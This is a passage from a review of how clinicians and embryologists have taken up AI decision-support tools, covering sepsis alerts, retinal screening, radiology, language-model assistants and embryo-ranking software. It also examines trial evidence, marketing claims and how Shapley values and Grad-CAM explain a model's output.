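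The study's design can't establish that responding quickly to alerts reduced deaths. It compared patients whose doctors quickly agreed with an alert to patients whose doctors did not. Every patient in the analysis had an alert, and nobody assigned them at random to a quick or slow response. At the same hospitals, clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert during evening and night shifts, or when the patient lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. Such patients may well be more likely to die regardless of the software. Adjustment accounts only for differences captured in the records, so it misses any that only the doctor at the bedside could see.

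The same problem affects the comparison of treatment times. The median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when clinicians promptly confirmed the alert than when they dismissed it or left it unanswered. A doctor who is already convinced that a patient has sepsis will both confirm the alert and order antibiotics.

Few randomised trials have tested this kind of tool. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts in emergency care, of which only three measured effects in practice. One of the three was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. The trial is better evidence than the TREWS figures that an alert can change what staff do, although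 faster antibiotics do not necessarily save lives.

### An accurate eye test in unsuitable rooms

Sepsis alerts compete with other alerts for attention. Google's retinal screening tool had an advantage in Thai clinics because it could end a long wait for results. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so nurses in these clinics photograph patients' eyes to screen for it. Before the tool, they sent the photographs to an ophthalmologist and could wait weeks for a reply. Most nurses felt able to judge whether disease was present, though their skill varied. The tool graded a photograph while the patient was still in the clinic.

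Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The obstacles they found were mostly physical. The system did not grade images below a set quality, and few of the clinics had a room that staff could darken properly for photography. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted. The protocol called for a specialist referral after a rejection, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections delayed results and lengthened queues.

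Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study that gave access to the tool, because a referral could mean a long journey and a day without pay, and they reasonably judged that the result might not be worth it. A heat map showing which part of the retina had influenced the grade would not have helped these nurses, because they were not objecting to the algorithm's reasoning.

The tool itself was accurate when the photographs were good enough. A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it prospectively in Thailand's national screening programme and found that it performed similarly to retina specialists. When it reported disease, it was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the specialists. Even so, the study warned that programmes must take the clinics' workflow and surroundings into account.

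### Three groups of radiologists

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina, 2022) describes how AI tools left radiologists less certain by often disagreeing with their first judgements without giving a reason. This happened in all three groups the researchers studied in the radiology department of a large American hospital: one used AI to look for breast cancer, one to look for lung cancer, and one to estimate the age of children's bones from X-rays.

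Only the lung group regularly considered the tool's results in its final judgements. Its members had worked out ways to question an unexplained result. They went back to the image to see what the tool might have picked up, and weighed its finding against their own. The other two groups didn't do this. They might look at the result, but they didn't use it in their reasoning.

This study is the best field evidence that opacity can stop experts from using advice. Some experts were still able to use it without an explanation from the software, but their method took time and required something to examine. A mark on a lung scan directs the radiologist to a particular spot, whereas a bone-age estimate is a single number. This can't fully explain why the groups differed, because the breast tool also marked places on the image. The study covered only three groups in one hospital, so it can't separate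 the effect of the tool from the effects of each group's habits and workload.

Galsgaard and Buch report something similar from two Danish hospitals, where radiographers and radiologists learned through daily work when to trust, question or override an AI tool. They describe this as a new form of expertise.

Staff may also come to depend on a tool because they are short of time. *No longer morally justifiable* (van Voorst, 2025) describes how pressure over waiting times led care staff to use AI in riskier ways. Interviewees included two radiologists at a Scandinavian hospital that had introduced a cancer-detection system a year earlier. When a department is short of time, heavy use of a tool is poor evidence that anyone there has made sure it works.

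### Language-model assistants

Doctors adopted language-model assistants much faster than they adopted earlier decision-support tools. In the American Medical Association's surveys, the share of physicians using AI at work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. Those figures include software that writes up visits or helps with billing, so they overstate how many doctors were asking AI for clinical advice.

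Much of this happened without any hospital decision. A doctor can open a general chatbot on a phone and ask about a drug interaction in ordinary words, without a purchase, training or a link to the patient record. Companies do not sell general chatbots as medical devices, so no regulator had to ask for an explanation of their outputs before doctors began using them.

These assistants appear to explain their answers in two ways. Many give reasons, but the model generates those reasons as it generates any other text, so they may not describe how it reached the answer. Medical search assistants such as OpenEvidence also cite journal articles. These citations let doctors check a claim against a source their profession already trusts, in the time it takes to read an abstract, but they don't explain anything about the model. They can also make an answer look well supported to a doctor who never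 opens the article.

The most informative deployment was at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without access to AI Consult, an assistant that ran on an OpenAI model. AI Consult automatically reviewed the electronic notes at set points during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Green meant no concerns, yellow offered advice the clinician could choose to read, and red brought up a warning the clinician had to view before continuing. The clinician always made the final decision.

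Independent physicians then examined a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. All the clinicians who had used it and responded to a survey thought it had improved their care. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. OpenAI took part in the research and so was partly testing its own product.

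At first, clinicians with access to the assistant left about as many red warnings unresolved as those without it. A difference appeared after Penda began promoting the tool. Respected colleagues showed others how to use it, and managers tracked how staff responded to warnings and gave them feedback. The model's written comments gave the same kind of explanation before and after that campaign, so they can't account for the change.

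### What the tools in use have in common

The three sepsis tools can be compared roughly by their numbers. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the published counts, and the studies defined sepsis differently, so small differences mean little.

| | Epic, 2018 version | Sepsis Watch | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 18% | – | 7% |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | – | 82% |
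| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 20% | 25% |
| Response from staff | 13% of alerts acknowledged at one health system | nurse calls doctor about every flagged patient | 89% of alerts evaluated |

TREWS flagged far fewer patients than Epic's first model did and caught a much larger share of the cases, so accuracy alone might explain much of the difference in their reception. It explains less about Sepsis Watch, where four in five high-risk alerts were wrong, but a nurse handled the false alarms so that each interrupted the doctor at most once. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of TREWS's success to having nurses and intensive-care doctors help design it. It acknowledges that the two systems also differed in their training data, their definition of the target and the support they received.

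Fit with existing work is the most consistent difference between the tools that staff used and those they avoided. TREWS appeared in the record that doctors already had open, and AI Consult read notes that the clinician was already writing. The Thai system needed darkness and a fast connection, which many clinics did not have. But "fit" is a loose idea, and it is easy to find in any tool that is already known to have succeeded. The Thai case is the most convincing because the researchers identified specific obstacles unrelated to the quality of the advice.

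Evidence from local patients also mattered at Duke, where clinicians could compare the model's scores with cases they remembered. TREWS users said they wanted validation on patients like theirs. But many hospitals adopted Epic's first model without such evidence, so a lack of it doesn't prevent a purchase. Staff may instead discover the tool's weaknesses themselves, through repeated false alarms.

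Nearly every success involved a trusted colleague, such as the nurse on the telephone at Duke, the department head who recommended TREWS, or the fellow clinician at Penda. This is encouraging for hospitals that can't explain their tools, but a colleague's recommendation can spread confidence in a bad tool as easily as in a good one. Duke's arrangement also takes up specialist nurses' time, which a smaller hospital may not be able to spare.

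Clinicians could easily check the advice without understanding the software, which may explain why they cared so little about how these models worked. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, a lung radiologist can look at the scan again, and the user of a search assistant can open the cited article. The output of early mammography software was also easy to check.

Clinicians who have tried only a prototype give explanations more weight. The Danish psychologists whom Kelly and colleagues interviewed had worked through synthetic patient records, and they said that seeing which answers counted for and against a treatment helped them trust the tool. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV clinicians a static mock-up with three illustrative patients, and these clinicians also saw explainability as critical to acting on a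 prediction. Neither group had seen the tool be right or wrong about real patients, so an explanation was one of the few things they could judge it by. Their tasks also differed from those of the TREWS users. Clinicians can check a suspicion of sepsis at the bedside, but not a forecast that a patient's HIV treatment will fail in the coming months.

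## How have embryologists received algorithms that rank embryos?

Fertility clinics use ranking software, and in experiments embryologists often change their choice after seeing a ranking. There is little sign that they resist the software, even though they have less chance than the HIV clinicians to compare a forecast with what happens. When an embryologist picks one embryo over another, the clinic often never learns what would have become of the other. There is no good evidence that the software gets more patients pregnant.

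### From grading by eye to deep learning

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a doctor collects a patient's eggs, and laboratory staff fertilise them and grow the embryos in an incubator for five or six days. By then the embryos that are developing well have become blastocysts, which are hollow balls of cells with an inner clump that can grow into a fetus and an outer layer that helps form the placenta. The clinic usually transfers one blastocyst to the womb and freezes the other usable ones, so an embryologist must decide which to transfer first.

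Embryologists traditionally rank embryos by eye. Under the widely used Gardner system, they give each blastocyst a number from 1 to 6 for how far it has expanded, then one letter for the inner clump of cells and another for the outer layer, with A the best. A 4AA therefore ranks above a 4BC. These judgements are not very stable. In *Evaluation of the Clinical Efficacy and Trust in AI-Assisted Embryo Ranking* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024), embryologists ranked the same sets of embryos twice, a month apart, and changed their answers to about a quarter of the questions.

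Time-lapse incubators photograph embryos every few minutes without anyone removing them. An embryologist can then mark on the film when each cell division happened, and a formula such as KIDScore turns those times into a score. Marking by hand is slow, and two embryologists may mark the same film differently. *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier randomised trials of such scores found no difference in ongoing pregnancies.

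Deep-learning tools need no marking by hand. The best studied is iDAScore, made by Vitrolife, a Swedish company that also sells the time-lapse incubators. It analyses 128 frames from 12 to 140 hours after insemination. One neural network extracts patterns across space and time, a second processes them as a sequence, and the output is a single score for each embryo. The embryologist can see the score but not what in the film produced it, which is why some critics want clinics to use only interpretable models to rank embryos.

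Other tools use a single photograph. Embryo Predict, from the American company Alife Health, combines six image networks and feeds their result into a logistic regression with the patient's age, the day of culture and whether the egg came from a donor. ERICA (Embryo Ranking Intelligent Classification Algorithm) extracts 94 features from a photograph to estimate whether the embryo has the normal number of chromosomes.

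### The missing outcomes

Training a model to predict pregnancy requires embryos with known outcomes, and only transferred embryos have them. The data for the first version of iDAScore covered 115,832 embryos from 18 clinics, but only 14,644, about one in eight, had been transferred and had a known outcome.

Developers have two ways to handle embryos that were never transferred, and both have drawbacks. If they exclude these embryos from training, the model learns only from embryos that embryologists had already picked as the best. It gets almost no information about the kinds they reject, including any they are wrong to reject. Such mistakes probably happen, since some embryos with low grades have produced healthy children. If developers instead count discarded embryos as failures, the model partly learns to imitate the embryologists who discarded them.

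How well a model performs in testing also depends on which embryos are included, because it is easy to tell a promising embryo from one that nobody would transfer. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's committee opinion *Artificial intelligence in the in vitro fertilization laboratory* (2026) cites an AUROC of 0.93 for IVY, an early deep-learning model. When *Towards Automation in IVF* tested iDAScore on 808 transfers of embryos with normal chromosomes, its AUROC for live birth was 0.66. The models and patients also differed, so the type of embryo may explain only part of the gap. But the second test is closer to an embryologist's task of choosing between several embryos that all look usable.

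In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, each question showed embryologists four embryos, only one of which had led to a pregnancy. They picked the right one 61% of the time when the four were at random stages of development. When all four were at the same stage, they picked it 32% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The missing outcomes also make it hard for embryologists to learn from experience. Suppose the software ranks embryo A first, but the embryologist prefers B and the clinic transfers B. If the patient becomes pregnant, A stays in the freezer and nobody finds out whether it would have done as well. If she doesn't, that is weak evidence against B, because even an embryo with normal chromosomes leads to a live birth only about 65% of the time. The clinic may transfer A later, but A will have been frozen and thawed, and the transfer will take place in a different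 month.

TREWS users at Johns Hopkins came to trust the system's sepsis alerts partly by watching how it behaved with different patients. Embryologists learn much less from watching a ranking tool. A clinic also can't use its own records to measure how appropriately embryologists rely on the tool, because it can't tell which recommendations were right. Researchers can instead randomly assign patients to different selection methods and compare pregnancy rates, or test embryologists on old images of embryos whose outcomes are known.

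### The iDAScore trial

Illingworth and colleagues ran the largest randomised trial so far, at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe between 2020 and 2022. They enrolled 1,066 women under 42 who had at least two early blastocysts on the fifth day. An embryologist first chose an embryo for each patient by its Gardner grade, following a priority list shared by all the clinics, and recorded the choice. A computer then assigned the patient either to the control group, where the clinic transferred the embryologist's choice, or to a group where it transferred the embryo with the highest iDAScore.

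The iDAScore trial compared the software alone with embryologists alone. Embryologists in the iDAScore group could not weigh the score against their own opinion, so the trial provides no evidence about how embryologists use the score as advice.

Clinical pregnancy, meaning a fetal heartbeat seen on ultrasound after seven to nine weeks, occurred in 248 of the 533 women in the iDAScore group (46.5%) and 257 of the 533 in the control group (48.2%). The difference was −1.7 percentage points. Its uncertainty follows from the size of the groups:

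standard error = √(0.465 × 0.535 / 533 + 0.482 × 0.518 / 533) ≈ 0.031

95% interval ≈ −1.7 ± 6.0, or −7.7 to 4.3 points

This noninferiority trial aimed to show that iDAScore was not worse than embryologists by more than 5 points, a margin fixed in advance. That required the whole interval to lie above −5. It reached down to −7.7, so the trial failed to show noninferiority, and a loss of 6 or 7 pregnancies per 100 patients remained possible. The trial didn't show harm either, because the interval also included zero and gains of up to 4.3 points.

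With an interval that wide, iDAScore would have needed a pregnancy rate about one point higher than the embryologists' to pass. Illingworth and colleagues partly blame the control group's pregnancy rate, which was higher than the 35.4% they had planned for. But the higher rate widened the interval by only about 0.3 points on each side. Their sample size calculation mattered more, because it wrongly assumed that iDAScore would do 5 points better than the embryologists. They estimate that a trial able to settle a difference as small as 1.7 points would need about 7,800 patients.

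Live births, which matter more to patients, were also slightly less common with iDAScore (39.8% compared with 43.5%). The confidence interval for the difference ran from −9.9 to 2.2 percentage points.

In the iDAScore group, the software and the embryologist chose the same embryo for 344 of 523 patients, or 66%. Gardner grades and iDAScores also broadly agreed in a comparison of more than 10,500 blastocysts, 70.7% of which had both a good grade and a high score. Ella Krasnitsky presented the comparison at the 2026 congress of the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE), according to EMJ's *AI in Embryology Expanding Beyond Embryo Selection* (2026). An article about the trial in The Conversation (2024) concluded that the tool would not radically change patients' results, because it mostly picks the same embryo as embryologists do.

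That is reassuring for the average patient but less so for the third who received a different embryo because of iDAScore. If they account for the entire 1.7-point gap, their chance of pregnancy fell by about 5 points, with an interval from roughly 23 points worse to 13 points better. This estimate can't be narrowed using the trial's data, because nobody ran iDAScore on the control group's embryos to identify which of those patients would have received a different one.

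The worrying subgroup result came when clinics froze all the embryos first and thawed one later. The iDAScore group then did much worse (49.5% compared with 61.3%), although it did slightly better when clinics transferred a fresh embryo (48.1% compared with 44.5%). Patients whose embryos were all frozen had more blastocysts to choose from, seven on average instead of four, so the method of choosing may have mattered more. The result may also be due to chance, as Illingworth and colleagues acknowledge.

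The clearest benefit was speed. In a side study of 38 patients at three laboratories, choosing an embryo took 21 seconds with iDAScore and 208 seconds by eye. That difference of about three minutes per patient would save a clinic with 1,500 patients a year around 78 hours of an embryologist's time.

The review *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* points out that even a perfect ranking changes only the order in which a patient receives her embryos. If she has all of them transferred, one at a time, her total chance of having a child stays the same. A better order could still spare her failed transfers, miscarriages and months of waiting, and it would matter more to patients who give up or run out of money before using every embryo.

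### How the maker presented the result

Vitrolife paid for the trial, and its employees helped design it and write it up, although independent organisations collected and analysed the data. Vitrolife's brochure *Revealing the potential* (2024) advertises "similar clinical pregnancy and live birth rates" and evaluation that is ten times faster. It gives the trial's title, which includes the word "non-inferiority", but omits that the trial failed to demonstrate non-inferiority. The company also offers a recorded talk by Illingworth, *iDAScore for embryo selection*, under the heading "First RCT confirms deep-learning AI effectiveness".

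The two pregnancy rates can fairly be called "similar", but "confirms effectiveness" overstates the evidence on pregnancy, because the trial can't rule out a loss of 7 percentage points. A summary on the website of Britain's Health Research Authority, which lists Vitrolife as sponsor, also goes too far when it describes greater efficiency "without compromising clinical outcomes".

People with no stake in iDAScore have made the same mistake. ASRM correctly reports that the trial failed to demonstrate noninferiority, but then adds that it showed no harm from selection by AI. Palmer, Chavez-Badiola and colleagues (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence guided feedback improve embryologists' selection of euploid embryos*, write that the trial demonstrated noninferiority, the opposite of its main finding. An embryologist who relies on second-hand accounts could easily believe that noninferiority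 has been established.

### Embryo Predict and its American clearance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Embryo Predict on 15 May 2026 because it found the software substantially equivalent to Eeva, an older time-lapse system already on the market. The FDA's summary (2026) describes two Alife Health studies whose results are easy to confuse.

A randomised trial at seven American clinics tested software that scores embryos. In the control group, embryologists chose embryos by their usual grading. In the other group, they graded the embryos as usual, then saw the software's scores, and could choose an embryo other than the top-scoring one if they or the doctor thought it necessary. The main analysis covered the 283 of 444 enrolled women who had a transfer and at least two suitable embryos to choose between.

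The other was a reader study, which involved no patients. Alife took images of 438 embryos that clinics had already transferred and grouped them into sets for 1,257 imaginary patients. Five embryologists chose one embryo for each imaginary patient, the software did the same, and the researchers looked up what had happened to the chosen embryos.

| | iDAScore trial | Embryo Predict, randomised trial | Embryo Predict, reader study |
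|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,066 patients | 283 patients | 1,257 imaginary patients |
| Choice in the AI group | highest score | embryologist who has seen the score | highest score |
| Pregnancy rate with AI | 46.5% | 72.9% | 62.3% |
| Pregnancy rate without AI | 48.2% | 68.0% | 61.0% |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | −1.7 (−7.7 to 4.3) | 4.9 (−5.7 to 15.6) | 1.3 (−1.3 to 3.9) |
| Margin | 5 | 10 | – |

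Embryo Predict's randomised trial succeeded and iDAScore's failed because the trials used different non-inferiority margins. Embryo Predict would have failed with a 5-point margin, since its interval extends to −5.7, and iDAScore would have passed with a 10-point margin. Whether a possible loss of up to 10 pregnancies per 100 patients counts as "not inferior" is a value judgement, and many patients would probably say it doesn't. The FDA states in its summary that the data do not support a claim of improved pregnancy outcomes over standard care.

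The reader study's results are also unimpressive compared with random choice. Of the 438 embryos, 62.6% had led to a pregnancy, so someone picking at random from the whole collection would have done about as well as the software (62.3%) or the embryologists (61.0%). The comparison is rough, since some embryos may have appeared more often than others among the imaginary patients. But it suggests that once embryologists have weeded out the poor embryos, neither they nor the software are much good at predicting which of the rest will lead to a pregnancy.

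The reader study's most favourable result for the software comes from the 255 cases in which all five embryologists chose the same embryo and the software ranked a different one first. The software's choice had led to pregnancy in 63.1% of these cases and the embryologists' choice in 54.5%. Together with the overall totals, these counts imply that the software did very slightly worse than the embryologists did on average when they disagreed among themselves, which is when a laboratory would most want a second opinion. The FDA cautions against reading much into such comparisons because the study was too small to establish superiority and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

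In this reader study, five embryologists looking at still images disagreed about the best embryo for 34.6% of the imaginary patients, and for 43.9% of those with three or more embryos. The trade site Femtech Insider, citing "published research", reported these figures as general rates of disagreement among fertility specialists rather than as results from this one study.

Alife Health also claims more in its marketing than the FDA clearance covers. In a press release about its European approval, the company says that the software ranks embryos by how likely they are to result in a clinical pregnancy, but according to the FDA's summary, the score is "not a direct prediction of clinical pregnancy".

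In September 2025 Fairtility, an Israeli company, announced that its CHLOE Blast was the first and only machine-learning software for embryo assessment to have FDA clearance. In June 2026 a press release, Alife Health's *RSC Bay Area Is First in the Nation to Deploy FDA-Cleared AI* (2026), made a similar claim for a Californian clinic using Embryo Predict. Both claims can be true, because one is about clearance and the other about use in a clinic. But in the text of the release, Alife says only that the clinic was the first to use *Embryo Predict* routinely, which is a much smaller claim than the headline. Eeva, the older device on which the clearance rests, also sorted embryos automatically, by tracking the timing of their cell divisions.

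### What embryologists do when they see a ranking

The Embryo Predict trial is a rare record of embryologists using a ranking with real patients. They transferred an embryo other than the top-scoring one in 25 of 133 cases (19%). In about half of these the two scores were nearly tied, but in 13 another embryo had scored clearly higher. Based on the published percentages, 19 of the 25 overrides led to a pregnancy (76%), compared with 78 of the 108 transfers of the top-scoring embryo (72%). The overrides did no obvious harm, but this doesn't show that the embryologists were right, since nobody knows whether the rejected embryos would have led to pregnancies. In a questionnaire, most of the embryologists said they would use the score for future patients, and none refused to.

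Simulations can test the quality of such choices, because the researchers know the answer for every embryo. Palmer and colleagues built one around ERICA, using images of embryos from which clinics had taken a few cells to count the chromosomes. This test gives a result even for embryos that are never transferred, but a normal chromosome count is only a stand-in for a healthy birth.

In the simulation, 19 embryologists worked through up to 150 invented patients each. For each patient, they ranked a handful of embryos by eye, aiming to put one with normal chromosomes first. They then saw ERICA's label for each embryo (optimal, good, fair or poor) and chose one to transfer. Afterwards the program showed whether that embryo was normal, and if it wasn't, they tried again.

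Working alone, the embryologists put a normal embryo first in 49% of cases, compared with 52% for ERICA and 40% for random choice. Many embryologists of all levels of experience changed their choice after seeing ERICA's labels, but Palmer and colleagues found no significant improvement or deterioration as a result. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the tests reported for this step compare junior, intermediate and experienced embryologists with one another, and none directly compares results before and after the labels appeared. Six of the team had stakes in companies that sell IVF technology, though a null result was probably not the result they wanted.

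A null result is to be expected, because people who can't tell good advice from bad can gain at most the tool's lead in accuracy over them, which here is three cases in a hundred. Embryologists who switched to ERICA's choice half the time, regardless of whether it was right, would gain one or two cases in a hundred, however many choices they changed. To do better, they would have needed a way to recognise ERICA's mistakes, which four one-word labels don't provide.

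Kim and colleagues' results look much more encouraging. Their 61 embryologists, most of them Korean, answered 90 questions, each asking which one of four embryos had led to a pregnancy. They got 38% right on their own and 50% right when given scores from the researchers' own model, which got 66% right by itself. Embryologists with up to five years' experience improved from 37% to 52%, and those with more experience improved from 40% to 50%.

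The researchers also calculated a "trust level" for each participant, based on how far the person moved towards the model's answers where the two had differed. A level of 0 means no movement and 1 means complete agreement. This measures reliance rather than trust. The average was 0.58 for juniors and 0.44 for seniors. Within both groups, those who relied more on the model scored higher.

That last finding is almost inevitable when the model is so much better than the people using it. The model was 28 points ahead, so anyone who switched to its answers in about 44% of disagreements, regardless of whether it was right, would gain roughly 12 points, as Kim and colleagues' participants did. Their improvement therefore does not show that they could tell when the model was right, and they would have done better by copying it every time. The juniors' greater reliance helped them only because this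 model was good at this test. The same reliance might not help in ordinary practice, where the iDAScore trial found no advantage for software.

The model's lead may not be as large in a laboratory. The embryologists had to judge single photographs taken at different clinics with different magnification and colour, while in their own work they can look at an embryo from several angles. Several of the researchers also worked for Kai Health, the company that developed the model.

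### What fertility specialists report

Shoham, Alexandroni and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends in the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Reproductive Medicine*, surveyed fertility professionals worldwide in 2022 and 2025 and reported that use of AI rose from 24.8% to 53.2%. The 2025 figure combines regular users (21.6%) and occasional users (31.6%), while the 2022 results only distinguish users from non-users. If most users in 2022 were regular users, regular use has not grown, and the reported increase depends on counting occasional users. In their discussion, Shoham and colleagues give a different figure for AI use in 2025, about 29.2%, which is the share of respondents who said they never used AI.

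A better comparison may be the share of all respondents who used AI to select embryos. That share rose from 21% (82 of 383) in 2022 to 33% (56 of 171) in 2025, which suggests some real growth, although the question wording differed. Neither survey is a reliable guide to embryologists as a group. Most respondents were physicians, and embryologists made up only 30% in 2022 and 35% in 2025. The researchers invited 3,890 IVF units to take part in each survey, so the 171 people who completed the second were probably more interested in AI than most.

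In a 2025 survey, 38% of respondents named cost as a barrier to using AI, and 34% named a lack of training. When asked about the greatest risk, 59% chose over-reliance on the technology, 23% chose errors and 11% chose privacy. Opacity was not among the leading answers to either question, though respondents were choosing from a list. 54% thought AI was at least moderately accurate at selecting embryos, and 32% were unsure. Thirty per cent said AI had improved results for their patients, but no trial has been able to show such an improvement.

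Palmer and colleagues describe an earlier international survey of embryologists in which about 73% were open to adopting AI in the near future, but only 5.4% felt extremely confident about using it in their own work.

The worry about over-reliance fits the experiments reasonably well. Embryologists readily change their choices, and they cannot reliably find out afterwards whether they should have. Cost is also a reasonable objection, because the only established benefit of such a tool is saving a few minutes per patient.

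### Professional guidance in 2026

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) advises proceeding with caution. Its 2026 opinion says AI grading currently offers advantages only in laboratory workflow, and calls for randomised trials or suitable alternatives before clinics adopt AI for choosing embryos. Its main objection is the lack of evidence that patients benefit, but it also lists the black-box nature of the algorithms among several unresolved questions, along with data ownership and regulation. It also warns about clinics that advertise unproven benefits for commercial advantage.

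ASRM suggests two reasons why algorithms have mostly failed to beat ordinary grading in trials. Developers train each algorithm on embryos from particular clinics, whose patients and methods may differ from those elsewhere. And grading a blastocyst by eye may already work so well that there is little room for improvement.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, makes no recommendation on time-lapse or AI embryo selection in its final guideline, *Procedures used during in vitro fertilisation (IVF)* (2026). In NICE's draft evidence review, *Embryo selection guided by continuous time-lapse sequence as a treatment add-on* (2025), the committee found no clinically important benefit for live births or pregnancies from time-lapse selection, with or without AI. It chose not to recommend against the technique because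 hospitals already use time-lapse incubators widely, and these may be good for embryos whatever their value for selection. The final guideline does tell clinics not to offer chromosome testing as a way to improve live birth rates, which weakens the case for tools such as ERICA that are designed to predict the result of that test.

The draft review relied on trials of older scoring systems such as KIDScore and Eeva and did not include the iDAScore trial. Its committee expected algorithms to improve with larger datasets but thought it too early to specify what research should test them.

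NICE based much of its review on the work of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, Britain's fertility regulator, which rates optional extras that clinics sell to patients. In October 2023 the authority gave time-lapse imaging a black rating, which means that moderate- or high-quality evidence shows no effect on most patients' chances of having a baby. The rating applies whether an embryologist or an algorithm analyses the images.

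According to NICE's review, the 2023 recommendations on add-on treatments from the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) advised against using time-lapse imaging to improve live birth rates. ESHRE has since updated its laboratory guidance in *The Revised guidelines for good practice in IVF laboratories (2026)*. ESHRE's list of key changes covers embryo transfer, sperm preparation and biopsy, but not AI.

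## How are explanations of a model's output produced, and are they accurate?

Embryo-ranking tools such as iDAScore give the embryologist a score without an explanation. Developers can explain such a score without changing the model by running a second method that estimates what the score depended on. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 user studies of decision-support tools that explain their output. More than 80% of the studies used post hoc methods of this kind, such as Shapley values and heat maps.

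Researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly describes what the model used to produce its output. A faithful explanation need not make medical sense. If a model detects pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful heat map highlights the label. A map that highlights the lungs would be inaccurate, even though it would be more reassuring.

### Shapley values

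Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a prediction among a model's inputs, and called the method SHAP. The credit φ for input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out *i* (including the empty set), and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is a weight, and the second is the change in the average prediction when input *i* becomes known. The result is the average of this change over every order in which the inputs could become known.

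Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of sepsis when it knows nothing about a patient, 30% when it knows only the lactate level (a blood measurement), 14% when it knows only the age, and 40% when it knows both. Two inputs can become known in two orders:

| Order | Credit to lactate | Credit to age |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 30 − 10 = 20 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Age, then lactate | 40 − 14 = 26 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
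| Average | 23 | 7 |

The model's predicted risk rises from 10% to 40%, and SHAP attributes 23 of those 30 percentage points to lactate and 7 to age. Lactate alone raises the risk by 20 points, and age alone raises it by 4. The remaining 6 points appear only when the model has both inputs, and SHAP splits them equally.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction among its inputs meets three conditions: the amounts add up to the prediction, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's amount doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. The proof is a strong argument for the formula, but it doesn't settle what it means for an input to be unknown. Most models need a value for every input, so the software fills the gaps with values from other patients and averages the results. The usual shortcut treats the inputs as independent,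 so it may combine one patient's heart rate with another's blood pressure and run the model on a patient who could not exist.

The credit each input receives also depends on the comparison patients. The 10% starting point is the average prediction for some group, and a group drawn from intensive care would have a higher average. Computing time also limits the method, because the number of sets of inputs doubles with each added input and passes a million at 20. The software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses a faster method designed for one type of model.

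### Why credit is not cause

The 23 points are the average rise in this model's prediction when the patient's lactate level is added to its inputs. They don't show that lactate causes sepsis, or that lowering it would reduce the risk by 23 points. Lactate often rises because tissues are short of oxygen, so it can be a sign of the illness rather than its cause.

For Epic's 2018 sepsis model, a Shapley value could correctly show that an antibiotic order raised a patient's score. A doctor who interpreted this causally would conclude that antibiotics cause sepsis. Researchers who use SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, often warn against this mistake. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which presents models that predict live births after fertility treatment, cautions that a high Shapley value for embryo quality does not show that improving embryo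 quality would change a patient's chances.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) describes how an input can get credit even when it has no connection to the illness, because it helps the model correct another input. Suppose a laboratory's analyser reads too high in some weeks. The week has nothing to do with who is ill, but a model given the week can use it to correct the test result, so the week gets credit. That credit is faithful to the model, but a doctor would find no medical reason for it.

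When inputs carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. Creatinine and urea both reflect kidney function, for example, so one model may rely more on creatinine and another on urea. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. After a hospital retrains its model, the top reason given for an alert might therefore change even though the predictions are no better or worse.

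Doctors may also read too much into a single value. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who sees the credit for one patient's age and assumes it would be similar for other patients of about the same age. It may not be, because the credit for age can depend on a patient's symptoms.

### How Grad-CAM colours an image

Shapley values suit a table of measurements better than an image, since a single pixel means little alone. Grad-CAM, the most familiar heat-map method, instead uses patterns that a neural network has already detected. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes its use on a network that reads chest X-rays. The network's last layers reduce each X-ray to a 10-by-10 grid and record how strongly each of 1,024 learned patterns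 is present in each cell.

Grad-CAM first calculates how much the score for a finding, such as fluid around the lungs, would rise if a pattern became slightly stronger. The average of this figure over the grid is the pattern's weight. For each cell, the method multiplies the strength of every pattern by its weight and adds up the products:

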